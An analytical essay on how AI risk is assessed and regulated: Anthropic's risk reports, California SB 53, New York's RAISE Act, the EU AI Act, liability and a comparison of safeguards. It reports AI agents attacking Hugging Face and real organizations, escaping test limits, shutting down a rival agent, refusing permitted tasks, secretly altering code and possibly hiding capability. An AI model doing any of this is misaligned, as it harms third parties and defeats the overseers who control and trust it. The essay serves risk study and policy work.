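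The judgment about weapons also depends on the judgment about misalignment. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 because Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1, which limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. That inference is sound only if the model was trying, because a model that concealed its skill would look just as weak. Anthropic considers strong covert capabilities unlikely, but one of the limitations listed in its Risk Report is that it may have underestimated them.

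The evidence on misalignment is less direct. The Risk Report covers events up to mid-July, two months before Opus 5.5 came out, so Anthropic is extending an argument about earlier models to a new one. However, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also added tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. The impossible tasks are a sensible addition because such tasks dominated the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face.

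Anthropic's "low" rating is one step worse than its "very low" rating in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. thezvi says Anthropic's argument leads to "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it was less certain of its reasoning. He agrees with that choice, though he finds several of the supporting arguments weak.

Outside reviewers have checked the argument in Anthropic's risk report but not the facts behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during that process. Reviewers who work only from a company's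 report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover incidents that the company left out or never noticed.

### California's three routes to catastrophe

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, obliges large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

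- provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons;
- engage in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Weapons assistance usually involves a person with a harmful aim, while evading control usually doesn't. Conduct without oversight could occur with or without such a person. This risk arises when a saboteur tells an agent to black out a city and leaves it unsupervised, and also when a company's agent attacks the grid without being told to.

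The clause depends on human oversight, not on the saboteur's aim, which leaves an odd gap. If the saboteur approves every step, there is meaningful human supervision, no chemical or nuclear weapon, and no obvious escape from anyone's control. A blackout that killed hundreds might then fall outside all three routes, even though the saboteur was more involved. The people behind the GTG-1002 campaign would be a borderline case because they stepped in at only a few critical points.

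The definition also excludes information that people can readily get from public sources and lawful activity by the federal government, which includes most military uses.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. From what is known, the Hugging Face attack would not have met that condition. It might have qualified under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But that category excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and it is debatable whether a hacking test counts as one. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the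 state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and their frameworks must address models that circumvent oversight.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The version legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and covered conduct by a model that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. A court would have had to decide which human state of mind the model's behaviour resembled. The amended act largely adopts California's definition and its threshold of 50, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California's definition doesn't entirely avoid this question of state of mind, because murder and theft also depend on what a person intended.

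A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes much further. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. This definition would cover an agent that buys eggs when its user only asked for the price.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act puts more weight on where a system works. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to assess the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This definition doesn't require malice, so it also covers an engineer who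 relies on a pump agent during a flood it was never built for.

For the pump agent, this approach avoids the argument about causes. If the agent is a safety component, its provider has to consider both a careless operator and a faulty target. But a law that classifies systems by their intended use works less well when an agent takes access than when it is given access. The agent that only manages the electricity bill isn't a safety component of the water supply, so the classification could miss it until it broke into the pump controls.

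The EU also has rules for general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as a systemic risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Stix and colleagues observe that the code doesn't require loss of control to be irreversible. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, defines it as a situation in which people have no clear path to regaining control. A runaway agent that its developer could stop within a week might therefore count as loss of control under the code but not under the report's definition.

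### When the user grants the access and the model supplies the harm

None of these definitions settles who should pay if a utility connects an AI agent to its pumps and the agent poisons the town without being told to. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 lets the attorney general impose civil penalties on developers that violate the act, but creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Victims would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence claims. EU rules that apply to products sold from December 2026 treat software as a product, so a person injured by a software defect can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

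The utility and the developer can share responsibility. The utility chose to connect the agent and set its cost target, while the developer trained the model and knew how it had behaved in tests. If the developer hid results in which the model ignored safety limits, it bears most of the blame. If it published them and the utility connected the agent anyway, the utility knowingly took the risk. A system card that discloses such results can therefore make a customer's conduct reckless rather than negligent, and the danger engineered rather than emergent.

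Anthropic divided the blame in a similar way after its own models broke into real organizations. *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which explains some of their behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't treat this as a full excuse.

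Someone also has to notice the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, recorded in transcripts that the company's first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as severe. thezvi asks how confident Anthropic can be that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model, when the company noticed the first three intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look.

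Outside a laboratory, the victim of an attack by an AI agent may not know who is responsible. Chocron and colleagues point out that the victim can't see which account is behind the attack, while the company that hosts the model has the account in its records but can't tell which of its many sessions did the damage. They propose that an authority such as the police plant distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the company to search its records from a short period for that text. If the agent's operator is merely careless, an unusual reference code is enough. A malicious operator might rewrite everything the agent reads, so the marker has to be part of details the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call.

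### Which safeguards address which danger

| Safeguard | If a person sets the harmful aim | If the harmful aim emerges |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening users** | Keeps out people who fail the check. | Does little, because a trustworthy person's agent can still go wrong. |
| **Refusals and filters** | Block requests that are recognizably harmful. | Help only if the agent's own steps look like something forbidden. |
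| **Alignment training** | Helps if it teaches the model to refuse harmful orders. | Makes harmful aims rarer. |
| **Limits on access** | Reduce what the order can achieve. | Reduce what the agent can do. |

Anthropic offers one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted users. For Opus 5.5, the company sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model and plans to give verified security professionals broader access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

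Credentials are an imperfect test of someone's aims. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have helped develop biological weapons. A check of credentials alone might have given them access.

Filters also block legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology. If only one biology question in 100,000 is malicious, a filter that wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest will reject about 1,000 legitimate questions for every malicious one it receives.

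Safeguards against misuse may leave emergent danger concentrated among trusted users. In the tests by Anthropic's partner and by the UK institute, the people in charge had no harmful aim, so it was reasonable for them to switch off the filters. The models that then attacked outsiders were being run by users whom a screening programme would approve. When someone gets a less restricted model because of a good reputation, the model's access needs tighter limits.

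Limits on access apply whether the danger is engineered or emergent. Help Net Security describes two that Anthropic introduced with Opus 5.5: a filter that checks a programming agent's actions before they take effect, and an open-source sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer. A sandbox would restrict both a saboteur's agent and one that became dangerous on its own. But it can't stop a model from explaining to a person how to make a weapon, because the person would do the physical work. Refusals and screening are essential against that danger.

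### Obedience and refusal

Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can reduce emergent danger but increase engineered danger. A perfectly obedient agent running a town's water pumps would never break into a control system unasked, but it would poison the town if the manager told it to.

The results for Opus 5.5 fit this pattern. Help Net Security reports that it tried to get round its assigned limits about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said that every attempt was minor and that the model reported it. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the public version's safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. Results from one model can't establish a general rule, and Anthropic may have changed several things in training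 at once. Still, a buyer who looked only at the first result would think the model safer in every respect.

Other evidence shows that a model can be both too obedient and too independent. ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 tried to evade the restrictions of its test environment to complete tasks, and shut down a rival agent in a simulation where agents competed for resources. It also sometimes resisted permitted tasks because it judged them harmful. In experiments by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some agents secretly changed code and others helped users commit fraud. Reducing one fault doesn't simply increase the other, so developers may be able to reduce both.

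One way to do so is to treat refusing and resisting differently. An agent that openly refuses the manager's order and does nothing more has prevented the poisoning without taking any power it wasn't given. An agent that pretends to comply, locks the manager out and runs the plant on its own judgement may also save the town, but the same habit would be disastrous when its judgement was wrong. A developer can train an agent to refuse openly and not to resist secretly. The agent must still decide which orders to refuse, and a clever manager can describe poison as a maintenance chemical, much as attackers have disguised the purpose of their requests to Claude.

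Refusal can also cause harm. If the agent stops work at night when nobody is on duty, the town may still lose its water. The utility needs an engineer who can take over, or pumps that return to a safe setting. It could also require a second person to approve any change to the chemical dose beyond a fixed range, which would block both the manager's order and a bad decision by the agent without relying on the model's judgment.

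### Separate assessments, or access first

The argument for assessing the two dangers separately is that a single score can hide an increase in one of them. If a new model is much less likely to exceed its limits but slightly more willing to help attackers, its average score might improve even though a power company with many disgruntled insiders became less safe. The two dangers also call for different tests and remedies, since background checks on staff, for example, won't correct a bad cost target.

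Stix and colleagues make the main argument for considering access first. They distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which a system fails without any conflicting aim, and argue that malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment completely. A utility whose AI agents had no harmful aims would still need to limit what a malfunctioning agent could do to its pumps. Access is also easier to inspect than aims. An engineer can list an agent's permissions in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic needed nearly 40 pages to argue that its models' hidden aims were probably not catastrophic.

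Limiting an AI's access also protects against causes of danger that nobody has thought of. thezvi objects that when a company lists eight dangers it has prepared for, its success with those eight is poor evidence about a ninth. A pump that physically can't deliver a lethal dose protects against the ninth too, as long as the danger comes through the pump.

Limiting access is a weaker starting point for a developer, which often doesn't know what its customers will connect to its model. Anthropic can't withdraw an agent's permission to run a pump if it doesn't know the agent is connected to one. It can measure and publish how often the model obeys malicious orders and how often it exceeds its limits. The utility can't retrain the model, but it decides what the model can access. It should settle that first, then use the developer's two figures to decide how much to trust the agent with the remaining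 access.
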